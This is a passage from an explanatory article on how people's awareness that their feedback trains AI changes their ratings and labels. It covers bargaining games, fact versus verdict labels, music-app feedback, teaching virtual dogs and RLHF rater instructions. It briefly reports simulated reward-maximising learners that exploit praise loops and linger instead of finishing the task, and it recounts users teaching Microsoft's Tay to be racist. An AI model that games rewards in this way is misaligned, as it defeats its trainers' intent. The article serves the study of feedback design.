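In the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* article that Government Technology republished, Treiman gave a similar example from driving. People who knew they were training a self-driving car might drive more carefully than usual, and the car would learn to stop at every yellow light. In a city like St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, such a car might cause accidents because the drivers behind it would not expect it to stop. Good behaviour during training can teach an AI the wrong lesson if it then works among people who behave normally.

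### From offers to chatbot answers

The bargaining experiments are relevant to raters who compare chatbot answers, even though these raters have no offer to reject. Unlike the managers and forensic experts, the participants had no employee to protect or client to please, but they still changed their answers when they believed that an AI would learn from them. In the ultimatum experiments, trainers shifted on average towards stricter standards. Chatbot raters might also shift together on qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as honesty, and a reward model would learn the shift as part of their preference. On qualities that people disagree about, such as how blunt a chatbot should be, there is no reason to expect all raters to shift in one direction.

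The participants were also ordinary people whom researchers recruited and assigned to train an AI. People who volunteer to train one may have different aims. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to be racist and antisemitic, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

The size of the effect is harder to generalize to paid raters. The control group in the ultimatum experiments heard nothing about AI training, while paid raters generally know they are working on an AI product. A more realistic comparison would be between raters who know this only vaguely and raters who have just read how a model will use their answers. The 2026 experiments come closest, though their participants played a short game for a bonus rather than following a company's rating instructions. Detailed instructions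 might leave raters less room to apply their own ideas of what the model should learn.

A rater may also have to misreport her judgment to teach the model. She might prefer answer A but mark answer B as better because she wants the model to learn from B. A responder who rejects $3 makes no false claim, whatever her reasons, so some people who would reject an offer to make a point might be unwilling to misreport a preference. On the other hand, the responder gives up money to teach the AI and the rater does not, so people who would accept the $3 might still be willing to change a rating.

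## Labels for rule breaking: asking for facts or for a verdict

Sometimes a rater can tell from the question what her answer will decide. If a company asks her whether a comment contains obscene language, she may think she is only describing the comment. But if the company asks whether the comment breaks a forum's rule against such language, she knows that a yes counts against the person who wrote it.

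A company that wants software to enforce the rule could train it on answers to either question. Factual answers look more objective, and the company may already have them from another project. It then only has to count each comment labeled obscene as a violation. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this shortcut in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found that it gave harsher verdicts than people would reach themselves.

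### Four invented rules

The researchers wrote four fictional codes. Each listed three features, and any one of them was enough to break the code. The last column shows how much more often raters' answers resulted in a violation label when they were asked about the facts than when they were asked for a verdict.

| Items | Features that break the code | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of outfits | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
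| Photos of meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Photos of dogs | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

Each set had 2,000 items. For every item, 20 Mechanical Turk workers answered the factual questions and 20 others gave a verdict. In all, 3,373 people from the United States and Canada took part. Workers answering the factual questions said yes or no to each of the three features without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a single yes as a violation. Workers giving a verdict read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer.

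Suppose raters see a calm, well-groomed dog that is rather big. If 12 of the 20 fact raters call it large and no one marks another feature, the researchers record a violation for those 12, or 60%. If 9 of the 20 verdict raters, who have read that large dogs are unsuitable for the building, say this dog breaks the code, the rate is 45%. A landlord who goes by the majority would ban the dog on the first set of labels and admit it on the second. These numbers are invented, but a 15-point gap is typical of the real dog photos.

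Fact and verdict raters differed by a statistically significant amount on 37.8% of the meals, and on up to 63% of the meals on which the fact raters disagreed among themselves. For comments, the set closest to real content moderation, the figure was only 3.5%. Chance alone could produce differences on up to 5% of items at the threshold the researchers used, so the evidence for comments comes from the average over all 2,000, not from any particular comment. The researchers also chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so an ordinary stream of comments would contain fewer close calls and probably a smaller gap between the two groups.

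Some of the gap could arise because fact raters have three chances to say yes by mistake, while verdict raters have one. If a fact rater wrongly marks each absent feature 5% of the time, she will record a false violation for 14% of harmless items (1 − 0.95³), while a verdict rater with the same error rate will do so for 5%. But two results count against this explanation. Verdict raters marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often than fact raters did, which extra chances for error would not explain. And when Balagopalan and colleagues had some verdict raters go through the features before giving the verdict, their verdicts did not change significantly.

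The groups were also less alike than random assignment would have made them, because the researchers filled them by releasing batches of jobs one after another. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for demographic differences, but they had demographic details for only some of the workers.

### From harsher labels to a harsher model

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained standard image and text models on each kind of label and tested them on new items against the verdict raters' answers. In all four sets, the models trained on fact labels were less accurate and more often flagged violations where the verdict raters saw none.

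To show how much this mattered, the researchers compared it with more familiar kinds of damage to training data. Using fact labels instead of verdict labels lowered accuracy about as much as adding noise to 20% to 40% of the labels, or throwing away between half and 95% of the data. For comments, they also compared it with the effect of model size, which developers spend a lot of effort on. Moving from ALBERT, a small language model, to the larger BERT improved accuracy by 2.1% when both learned from fact labels. Keeping ALBERT and switching to verdict labels improved it by 5.5%. However, the comment results varied a good deal between training runs, and this comparison was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

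The harshness comes from where raters draw the line. Suppose fact raters call a dog large from about 25 kilos and verdict raters from about 30. A model trained on the fact raters' labels will ban dogs between those weights. A million more labels from the same raters would only make it match the 25-kilo line more precisely.

A model that must answer yes or no can also enlarge a small difference. If 52% of fact raters and 48% of verdict raters see a violation, the labels differ by only 4 points, but two models that each follow their own raters' majority will give opposite answers. This may be why the two comment models differed by more than the labels did. Among comments that mentioned men or women, the model trained on fact labels predicted violations about 13 to 15 percentage points more often than the model trained on verdict labels. Those comments may also have been unusually contentious,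 so the comparison is only suggestive.

It is unclear how often companies reuse labels in this way, because developers rarely disclose how they collected their labels. Balagopalan and colleagues "strongly suspect" that it is standard practice, but they could name only a few likely cases, including software that checks clothing on construction sites and software that monitors students during online exams.

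### Whether awareness explains the gap

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that verdict raters gave close calls the benefit of the doubt. Someone who wrongly calls a dog large has made a mistake about a dog, while someone who wrongly says that it breaks the code may have harmed its owner. A little decision theory shows how this could produce different answers from people who see the same thing. A rater who wants to keep the expected cost of her mistakes low should say yes only if her confidence exceeds:

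$$\frac{\text{cost of a wrong yes}}{\text{cost of a wrong yes} + \text{cost of a wrong no}}$$

If both mistakes are equally bad, a rater should say yes whenever she is more than 50% confident. If a wrong yes is twice as bad, she needs to be 67% confident. A rater who is 60% sure that the dog is large would therefore answer yes to the factual question and no to the verdict question, and both answers would be honest.

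The largest gaps across the four sets were for meals and dogs, which does not fit very neatly with the idea that raters were lenient because they feared harming someone. On that idea, one might expect the largest gaps for outfits and comments, where the code condemns something a person wore or wrote. The meal and dog sets may have had vaguer features, but the wording of their codes suggests another explanation. A dog that broke the code was "unsuitable for apartment living" and a meal was unfit for a school. Most people have their own opinions about both. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments* describes the dog question as whether the animal was fit to be in an apartment. Some verdict raters may have answered from common sense and paid little attention to the list of features.

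In *Study*, an MIT News article about the paper, senior author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that people would label features differently if they knew the features "would be used for a judgment". The experiment does not establish this claim about label-use awareness, because the verdict raters differed from the fact raters in two ways: they knew the rule, and they had to give the verdict themselves. Balagopalan is more careful in the same article and says that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens".

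| Group | Saw the code | Reported the features | Gave the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact raters | No | Yes | No |
| Fact raters who knew the setting | No | Yes | No |
| Verdict raters | Yes | Yes, as reasons | Yes |
| Missing group | Yes | Yes | No |

The group in the second row comes closest to a test of awareness. Its members answered the factual questions after hearing, for example, that the researchers wanted to know whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". They could guess that someone would judge the outfits, but they did not know the code or that a single yes meant an outfit broke it. Even with this hint, their labels differed significantly from the verdict raters' in all four sets, and for meals and dogs they did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary fact raters. For comments, the hint raised the share of items on which fact and verdict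 labels differed from about 4% to 10%.

The verdict raters reported features while knowing the code, but their own verdict, given before or shortly after, decided whether the item broke the rule. No raters answered only the factual questions while knowing that their answers would decide this.

The missing group would read the code, be told that one yes counts as a violation, and then say whether the dog is large, well groomed and aggressive. Suppose, as before, that fact raters produce a violation rate of 60% for a borderline dog and verdict raters 45%. If the missing group also produced 60%, knowing how their answers will be used would make no difference, and the gap would come from asking people for a verdict. If it produced 45%, that knowledge would be enough to produce the whole gap, as Ghassemi assumes. A figure in between would suggest that both matter.

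The result could also fall below 45%. A verdict rater who thinks the dog is large but harmless can say that it does not break the code. A rater in the missing group who thinks the same could spare the dog only by denying that it is large, just as some teachers in New York could help a student only by finding another point. Some raters would give that false answer, so telling fact raters the rule could make their factual answers less trustworthy.

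Even this experiment had no real stakes, because the codes were fictional and no tenant could lose a dog. The researchers also did not vary whether raters knew that their labels would train a model.

### Which label is the right one

Balagopalan and colleagues tested every model against the verdict raters' answers, which made those answers the standard. If they had used the fact raters' answers instead, the models trained on verdict labels would probably have looked too lenient. Whether fact labels make a model too harsh therefore depends on which labels are correct.

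The case for the fact labels is that the code bans large dogs, so a rater who agrees that a dog is large has agreed that it breaks the code. If she still labels the dog as allowed, she has replaced the rule with her own preference, and she may not be equally lenient with every dog. People who have to follow a rule can also plan around its wording more easily than around a stranger's leniency.

Balagopalan and colleagues reply that such software is meant to reproduce the judgments people reach, so the right label is arguably the one people give when they judge. They add that human institutions rarely settle the facts before applying the rule. A jury usually returns only a verdict, and justices of the US Supreme Court vote on the outcome before one of them writes the reasons.

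Research on how people understand rules gives this some support. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments in which people relied on both a rule's wording and its purpose. In one example, an apartment owner bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A guest who walks in wearing brand-new shoes breaks the rule's wording without defeating its purpose, but a fact label would record only that the guest wore shoes.

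But the verdict raters in the dog experiment reported fewer of the features. If they had simply been making exceptions of this kind, they would have marked the dog as large and still let it through. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* discusses a habit called excuse validation that might explain this. People who see that someone broke a rule through no fault of their own sometimes claim that no rule was broken. A verdict rater might likewise have decided to spare the dog and then adjusted her view of its size. If so, her verdict may be sensible, but her reasons are a poor record of the facts.

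The fact raters' answers are no more literally true than the verdict raters', because the code doesn't define how big a large dog is. Both groups had to choose a cutoff, and they chose different ones. Much of the dispute would disappear if the code banned dogs over 25 kilos. Where a rule has to stay vague, the choice of labels depends on how the software is used. If it removes comments by itself, verdict labels seem better, because with fact labels it would treat commenters more harshly than human judges would. If it only flags comments for a moderator to read, false alarms do less harm and fact labels may be safer.

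Collecting verdict labels also means choosing whose verdicts to use. In Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Balagopalan said that if an algorithm were judging her, she might want to know that it had learned from judgments about people like her. Her paper recommends collecting new verdicts under conditions that limit bias, which would cost much more than reusing old decisions.

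Evidence from trained moderators is inconclusive. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) compared professional raters' decisions on 500 comments with the public text of the policies. The researchers thought that at most 2% of the comments the professionals had flagged might comply with the policies, but that 8% of those they had passed might break one. This looks like the same leniency. But the researchers had no training as policy raters, so the professionals may have understood better what the policies prohibit. The researchers also warn that many of the comments that passed were offensive without being bad enough to break a policy.

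### When the judge is a model

More recent moderation systems can work without labels. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes a shift from training models on labelled examples to putting the written policy in a language model's instructions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann and Turk, 2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that takes a developer's policy and a post and returns a decision with an explanation. Developers still have to choose whether to ask the model for facts or for a verdict.

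*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) compared two ways of using a language model to apply a policy. In one, the model extracted the facts and a separate logic program applied the rule. In the other, the model read the policy and gave the answer itself. For airline baggage fees, three of the four models tested got at least 94% of cases right by extracting facts, while none exceeded 38% by answering directly. For a workplace conduct policy, both methods scored between 93% and 97%, and neither had a consistent advantage. A suitcase's weight doesn't depend on how the figure will be used, but deciding whether a message is harmful already requires a judgment, so separating the facts from the verdict achieves little in that case. The same is probably true of human raters, which suggests that fact labels are safest to reuse when the facts are measurements.

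AI judges can also be inconsistent, in a way that resembles the gap between raters asked for facts and raters asked for a verdict. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had six models judge 500 conversations against a simplified list of 57 rules from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. Each model applied every rule twice, once on its own and once as part of the full list. Depending on the model, verdicts differed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, and almost all of the changes were towards leniency with the full list. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57.

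The experiment shows that leniency can appear without any fear of harming someone, at least in a model. Both of its questions asked for a verdict, so it does not repeat the comparison between facts and verdicts, and it is not evidence about what human raters know or feel. The result also matters for safety labels, because developers often have a model check one rule at a time and then combine the results, which may produce a stricter standard than the same model would apply to the guidelines as a whole.

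Such shifts do not always go in the same direction. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) compared language models' answers to descriptive and normative versions of the same scenarios, in areas including hiring and content moderation, and recorded whether each answer treated people equally. One model, Qwen3-32B, switched between equal and unequal treatment in 36% of scenarios. It became more equal in 21% and less equal in 15%, so the average moved by only 6 points. Two sets of labels can therefore have similar averages without being interchangeable.

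Real policies are also more complicated than the four invented codes. The policies behind *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of moderation models, include rules about context and justification, some of which override others. For example, a policy may allow a news report to quote words that it would ban in a threat. If a developer collects fact labels for the banned content but not for the exceptions, a model trained on those labels will be too harsh even if every rater uses the same threshold.

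Liao and colleagues trained one judge so that its verdicts on the full list agreed better with its verdicts on single rules. They consider it equally valid to train the single-rule verdicts to match the full-list ones, and ask only that developers make the choice openly.

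## Feedback to a system the rater will use again

Unlike the raters who judged strangers' outfits and dogs, a person who presses "like" in a music app has something to gain from her rating, because the app may use it to choose her next songs. This gives her a reason to press "like" on a song she dislikes, or not to press it on one she enjoys. She wants the app to suit her better, whereas a partisan who overstates her trust in a news site is trying to change what other people see. The company that runs the app also wants it to suit her, but her presses can still mislead the company later.

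### The music-player experiment

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657 of them, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose popular songs at random from 16 genres, regardless of what the listener did, so differences between the groups had to come from what the researchers had told them.

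At the start, the researchers told half the listeners that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend new music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music the general population likes. Before the second session, they told a third of the listeners that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. They told the remaining third nothing about how the algorithm learned.

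The table shows how each message changed behaviour in the second session. The first row compares listeners who expected recommendations with those who did not. The other two rows compare listeners who were told how the algorithm learned with those who were told nothing about it.

| Message | Songs liked or disliked | Average time per song |
|---|---|---|
| You will get personal recommendations | 3.6 more | About a fifth shorter |
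| Likes and dislikes matter more | 2.9 more | No significant change |
| Listening time matters more | 3.0 fewer | No significant change |

Listeners who were told that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, about 1.8 times as many as the 6.4 rated by those who were told that listening time mattered. The paper's abstract gives a ratio of 1.9.

In the listening-time group, 23% rated at most one song, compared with 15% of those who heard nothing about how the algorithm learned and 4% of those who heard that likes mattered. Nobody had told the listening-time group to stop pressing the buttons, but they seem to have inferred that the buttons now counted for less. They also appeared to stay longer on some songs and leave others sooner, which would make their tastes easier to detect from listening time alone, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

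### Whom the listeners were helping

Cen and colleagues interpret these changes as attempts to get better recommendations. However, the message about likes had about the same effect on people who expected recommendations as on people who did not, which the researchers call surprising. If better recommendations were the only motive, the effect should have been larger among people who expected them. Listeners with nothing to gain may have wanted to help the researchers learn what people like, much as some players in the ultimatum game gave up money to train an AI that only strangers would encounter.

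Participants may also have pressed the buttons because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Cen and colleagues reply that people changed behaviour that no instruction had mentioned. The listening-time group pressed "like" and "dislike" less, and people who expected recommendations used controls such as pause more. This makes simple obedience unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a wish to help, since a helpful person would also stop pressing buttons she thought the algorithm ignored.

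People who expected recommendations skipped three more songs within the first five seconds of play, so they got through more songs in the same five minutes. In an analysis in the paper's appendix, they did not rate a significantly larger share of the songs they heard. The messages about how the algorithm learned from likes or listening time did change that share. Expecting recommendations therefore seems mainly to have made people sample more music, rather than changing how readily they rated each song.

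There is some evidence that people responded out of self-interest. The prospect of recommendations led people who often used services like Spotify to rate 4.7 more songs, but led occasional users to rate only 1.5 more (p = 0.03 for the difference). Frequent users presumably had more use for good recommendations, though they were also more familiar with the buttons.

### What listeners said they did

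Afterwards, 53% of the listeners said they had definitely or probably changed how they interacted with the songs between sessions. The rest had also responded to the messages about likes and listening time, so some people may adjust their feedback without noticing.

The researchers then asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to recommendation algorithms in daily life or hide things from them. About 47% clearly described doing so, 28% did not, and the rest were unclear. These percentages are uncertain because the researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten sessions, and the share it counted as a clear yes had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. The question also gave two examples of the behaviour, which may have prompted people to remember or claim it.

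Participants' answers show their reasons more clearly. One participant hated a Blink-182 song in the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk, explaining, "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Another withheld a thumbs-up from songs they liked, to keep similar artists from filling their feed. A third participant left YouTube videos playing while out of the room, to stay unpredictable.

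### When the likes train another algorithm

The punk fan's thumbs-up was useful if the algorithm responded to it by playing more punk. If the company later switches to an algorithm that replays songs people have liked, the same thumbs-up will bring back a song the listener hates. The company can't tell from its records that the thumbs-up wasn't meant as praise.

Withheld likes cause a similar problem. Suppose a listener enjoys eight out of ten dance songs and eight out of ten jazz songs. She has noticed that when she likes one dance song, the app plays her far too many others, so she gives a like to eight of every ten jazz songs but only two of every ten dance songs. The app then plays her a good mix. Later, the company uses her old likes to train a new algorithm that doesn't overreact to liked dance songs. The new algorithm will estimate that she enjoys jazz four times as often as dance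 music, and will play her hardly any dance music.

Comparisons between algorithms can also mislead. In the experiment, all listeners heard songs from the same random pool, yet one group rated far more of them than another. A company that measured success by button presses would have concluded that one algorithm was choosing much more engaging songs. Cen and colleagues point out that likes could even rise because people enjoy their recommendations less and are trying to change them.

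Users may be right to adapt, since someone who knows how an algorithm learns may give it better information than someone who doesn't. But the experiment did not test whether listeners who adapted got better recommendations. Listeners in daily life also have to guess how the algorithm works, and those who guess wrong may give it misleading feedback even when they are trying to improve its recommendations.

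### Praise for progress

People who train a robot or a virtual animal can watch it change as they give feedback, which makes it easier to see what they use the feedback for. Developers have sometimes let a person control the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) questioned whether people give rewards the way such a program requires, and studied how people taught a simulated robot in real time.

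MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, later found a specific mismatch. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, workers gave feedback on a slider that ran from −50 (a mild electric shock) through 0 ("do nothing") to 50 (praise and treats).

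The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, others saw an alright dog that took a needlessly long detour around them, and others saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the long detour. If the dog had been bad, the detour was an improvement, and workers praised its first step with an average score of 9.8. They punished the same step when it was not an improvement, giving it an average of −18.3 if the dog had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

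MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the learner usually does:

$$\text{advantage} = \text{value of this action} - \text{value of the learner's usual behaviour}$$

Suppose the shortest permitted route is worth 10 points, the detour 6 and the route across the green squares 2.

| Dog's usual behaviour | Value of usual behaviour | Advantage of the detour | Average feedback in the experiment |
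|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 9.8 |
| Alright | 6 | 6 − 6 = 0 | −18.3 |
| Good | 10 | 6 − 10 = −4 | −10.8 |

The model predicts the sign of the feedback in the first and last rows but not in the middle one. It predicts no feedback when an alright dog takes its usual detour, but workers punished the dog. They may have lost patience when they saw the same detour for the third time. They seem to have judged the dog partly by its past behaviour and partly by how well it should have been doing by then.

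An algorithm that takes feedback as a fixed score for the step would treat these workers as inconsistent, although they were all trying to move the dog towards the same route. Similarly, a chatbot user might praise a mediocre answer because it is shorter than the last one, then criticise an equally short answer a week later because she now expects better.

### A loop that pays more than the goal

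Praise for progress can also cause trouble when the learner tries to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose a dog has to walk three steps from a gate to the door of a house. Its owner gives praise worth 1 point for each of the first two steps and a biscuit worth 3 points for going in, which ends the session. She does nothing when the dog steps back.

| What the dog does | Steps | Total reward |
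|---|---|---|
| Walks straight in | 3 | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 |
| Steps forward and back 6 times, then walks in | 15 | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| Steps forward and back 60 times and never goes in | 120 | 60 |

Every reward was for a step in the right direction, but together the rewards encourage the dog to delay. A bigger biscuit would not fix this, because the dog could still collect extra praise before going in. The owner has to ensure that the dog gains nothing by stepping back and forward again, either by taking away at least a point for each step back or by rewarding only the arrival.

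In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people avoid such loops. In their first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on single steps by 24 different virtual dogs. They also judged which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would enjoy overall. By those judgments, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would find worth repeating.

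These people never saw a dog exploit a loop, so they may not have noticed that their feedback allowed it. The researchers therefore had 180 people train virtual dogs that learned from their feedback over ten simulated days, with a bonus that depended on how well the dog would later do alone. Some dogs tried to maximise reward, while others took a reward to mean that a step was correct and a punishment to mean that it was wrong. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably learned to go into the house, while the reward-maximising dogs lingered on the path to collect praise.

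A simulated teacher that rewarded only the arrival and punished wrong steps eventually succeeded with every kind of dog, so the task was possible. But people did not reduce their praise for the early steps when a dog exploited that praise. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern when the dogs never acted at random, and people also struggled to teach reward-maximising learners shown on screen as children.

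The researchers conclude that people use rewards to communicate what they want the learner to do, which fits the results better than the idea that people design incentives. But not everyone sent the same message. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, while 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. The failure to adapt may also have another explanation, since a person who sees a dog pacing up and down may not realise that her own praise is causing it, whatever she meant by the praise.

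People reduce their praise as a learner improves. In another experiment, the dog followed the path perfectly for seven simulated days, and rewards for the early steps fell steadily but didn't disappear. By the end, the total reward for the longest loop the researchers had tested was no longer clearly positive, though shorter loops could still have had a positive total.

### Treating praise as advice about current behaviour

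MacGlashan and colleagues designed Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), an algorithm for this kind of teaching. In the basic version, praise for an action makes the learner more likely to repeat it in that situation, punishment makes the learner less likely to repeat it, and no feedback leaves the learner unchanged.

Suppose the dog on the path starts out equally likely to step forward or back. Praise for stepping forward might raise the chance of doing so to 60%, so the chance of stepping back falls to 40%. Further praise makes stepping forward still more likely, and the owner's silence after a step back doesn't reverse this. The dog ends up stepping forward at every square until it enters the house. It doesn't learn to pace up and down for more praise, because COACH never adds up the praise that a route would earn.

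If feedback matches the advantage on average, COACH gradually improves the learner's behaviour until no small change would improve it further. A trainer can also be stricter than the formula by the same amount for every action available in a given situation without changing the average direction of learning.

The advantage also shrinks to zero as a good action becomes routine, so COACH works with trainers who gradually stop giving praise. An earlier method, TAMER, treats feedback as an estimate of how good an action is, so fading praise can lead it to abandon a good action. The researchers used TAMER to train a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward. The single reward was so much weaker than the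 earlier ones that it lowered the estimated value of staying still.

With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, while with TAMER it learned only the three simpler ones. This was more a demonstration than a fair comparison, because one of the paper's authors trained the robot, using teaching strategies that COACH was designed to support. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to learn from raw images in Minecraft.

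### Mistaking a user for a teacher

Some people teach a system through their feedback and others simply react, but a developer may be unable to tell which kind of person is using the system. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for someone who simply acts on her preferences or to make the opposite mistake.

A literal person, in their terms, simply pursues what she wants, while a pedagogic person chooses her behaviour to teach a literal robot. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is teaching. Milli and Dragan prove that a literal robot with a pedagogic person does better than a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The order follows from the definitions, if both robots make the best possible use of what they assume:

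$$\text{teacher, literal robot} \;\geq\; \text{non-teacher, literal robot} \;\geq\; \text{non-teacher, pedagogic robot}$$

The first step holds because a teacher chooses whatever behaviour works best with a literal robot, and acting naturally is one of her options. The second holds because the literal robot already draws the best conclusions from natural behaviour, so a robot with a different assumption cannot do better.

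For example, suppose a music app treats every like as an attempt to teach it what to play. If a listener likes one Blink-182 song because she enjoys it, the app treats that as a request for punk in general. If she doesn't rate the next jazz song because she is washing the dishes, the app may treat that as a request to avoid jazz. If the app instead treats a like only as a sign that she enjoyed the song, a listener who understands this can adjust her likes to get the music she wants.

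The proof gives developers a reason to take feedback at face value when they are unsure, but only if teachers know how the system learns. Ho's participants taught reward-maximising dogs as if the dogs would interpret praise as a sign that they had taken the right step. The listener who withheld likes from dance songs understood the old algorithm, but the company used her likes to train a new one. In both cases, the person chose feedback to suit a different learner from the one that received it, so the first step of the proof does not apply.

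### Chatbots that adapt to one user

A user would have many of the same reasons to teach a chatbot that remembers her ratings as she has to teach a music app. She would also have much more influence than a rater on a large training project, because hers might be the only ratings her version of the chatbot learns from. But none of these experiments involved a chatbot, and ten minutes with a music player is weak evidence of how people treat an assistant they have used for months.

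If the music results carry over, users who read that the chatbot learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down would press them more often than users who read that it learns from the conversation itself, even if the answers were equally good. A company that compared the two versions by counting thumbs would then be measuring the effect of how it described the memory feature more than the quality of the answers.

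The risk is greater if the company pools personal ratings to train a model for everyone. Suppose a nurse gives a thumbs-down to a clear explanation of blood pressure because she doesn't want her chatbot to explain the basics again. Her rating is useful feedback for her own chatbot, but in the pooled data it counts against an answer that would have suited most patients. The company could reduce the problem by giving users a way to say "less of this for me" without rating the answer.

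## Preference ratings that train language models

After the nurse gives her own chatbot a thumbs-down, she can see whether its answers change. A paid rater who compares two answers for a company may never find out what happened to her rating. She generally knows that she is working on an AI model, but she may not know whether "much better" counts more than "slightly better", or whether the company will discard her rating. A rater needs these details if she wants to steer the model, and knowing them may change her ratings even if she has no wish to steer it.

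### What raters hear about the work

Published instructions mostly explain how to judge an answer. In the evaluation described in *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's language model for businesses, raters saw a prompt and answers from two competing models. They scored each answer from 1 to 5, could mark common faults, and then stated a preference on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, used a similar scale. Its instructions asked for an overall preference and avoided suggesting that more personal answers were better.

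The two scales look alike, but the teams counted the answers differently. The Command A team treated slight and strong preferences as equal wins, and a tie as half a win. The memory researchers had people repeat 75 comparisons and found that slight preferences often changed sides, so they tested models only on the comparisons that people had marked "much better". A rater who slightly preferred the more cautious answer would therefore gain nothing by overstating her preference in the Command A ratings. In the memory study, if she knew the rule, she could overstate it to keep in the test a comparison that her honest answer would have excluded.

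Researchers can also withhold facts that could bias raters. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit in which raters with science or technology degrees compared two anonymous answers. They saw a reference answer, but no model names, training methods or automatic scores. The instructions told them to put correctness first and to consider length, fluency and politeness only when the answers were otherwise tied. Hiding the model names and training methods makes it hard for raters to favour a particular company or method, but they can still favour cautious answers.

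Some projects explain more to workers. In 2020 the organisers of a South Korean government project taught all their workers the basic principles of algorithms before the workers labelled objects and actions in video clips. *A Labeling Task Design for Supporting Algorithmic Needs* (You, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports that workers were excited to see the software's feedback improve as it learned from their labels. Since everyone had the same training, the project can't show whether the training changed the labels.

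Raters' assumptions about the model may matter as much as what they know about their ratings. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Confirmation bias* that raters may assume a model is very competent, because otherwise nobody would pay them to evaluate it. They told participants that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" and had them judge its answers to difficult questions. In one of their two experiments, participants became more confident in the answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The research itself may have contributed to that confidence as much as what they had heard about the model.

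A textbook with the same title as Liu and colleagues' survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), points out that companies keep their work on training models with human ratings closed, so outsiders cannot measure whether a finished commercial model behaves as the instructions to its raters specified.

### Teaching raters what a comparison means

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed what raters understood about a comparison. The raters compared short clips of a delivery vehicle moving around a grid. In a simple version of the game, each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 point, and reaching the destination earns 50 points and ends the trip.

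There are two sensible ways to compare such clips. Suppose the destination is five moves away when both clips begin, and each clip shows three moves:

| Clip | Points during the clip | Moves still needed | Best possible final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects a coin but ends up farther away | −3 + 1 = −2 | 6 | −2 − 6 + 50 = 42 |
| Drives straight towards the destination | −3 | 2 | −3 − 2 + 50 = 45 |

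A rater who counts the points so far (partial return) will choose the first clip. A rater who judges the driver's decisions (regret) will choose the second, because the first driver has wasted 3 points. If raters judge decisions, an algorithm designed for raters who count points may infer from their choices that people dislike coins.

The researchers taught everyone the scoring and then tried several ways of steering raters towards one measure or the other. The table shows whether the raters' choices fitted the intended measure significantly better than a control group's did.

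| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards points so far | Towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught raters to calculate and apply the figure | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught this in one game, then tested raters in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

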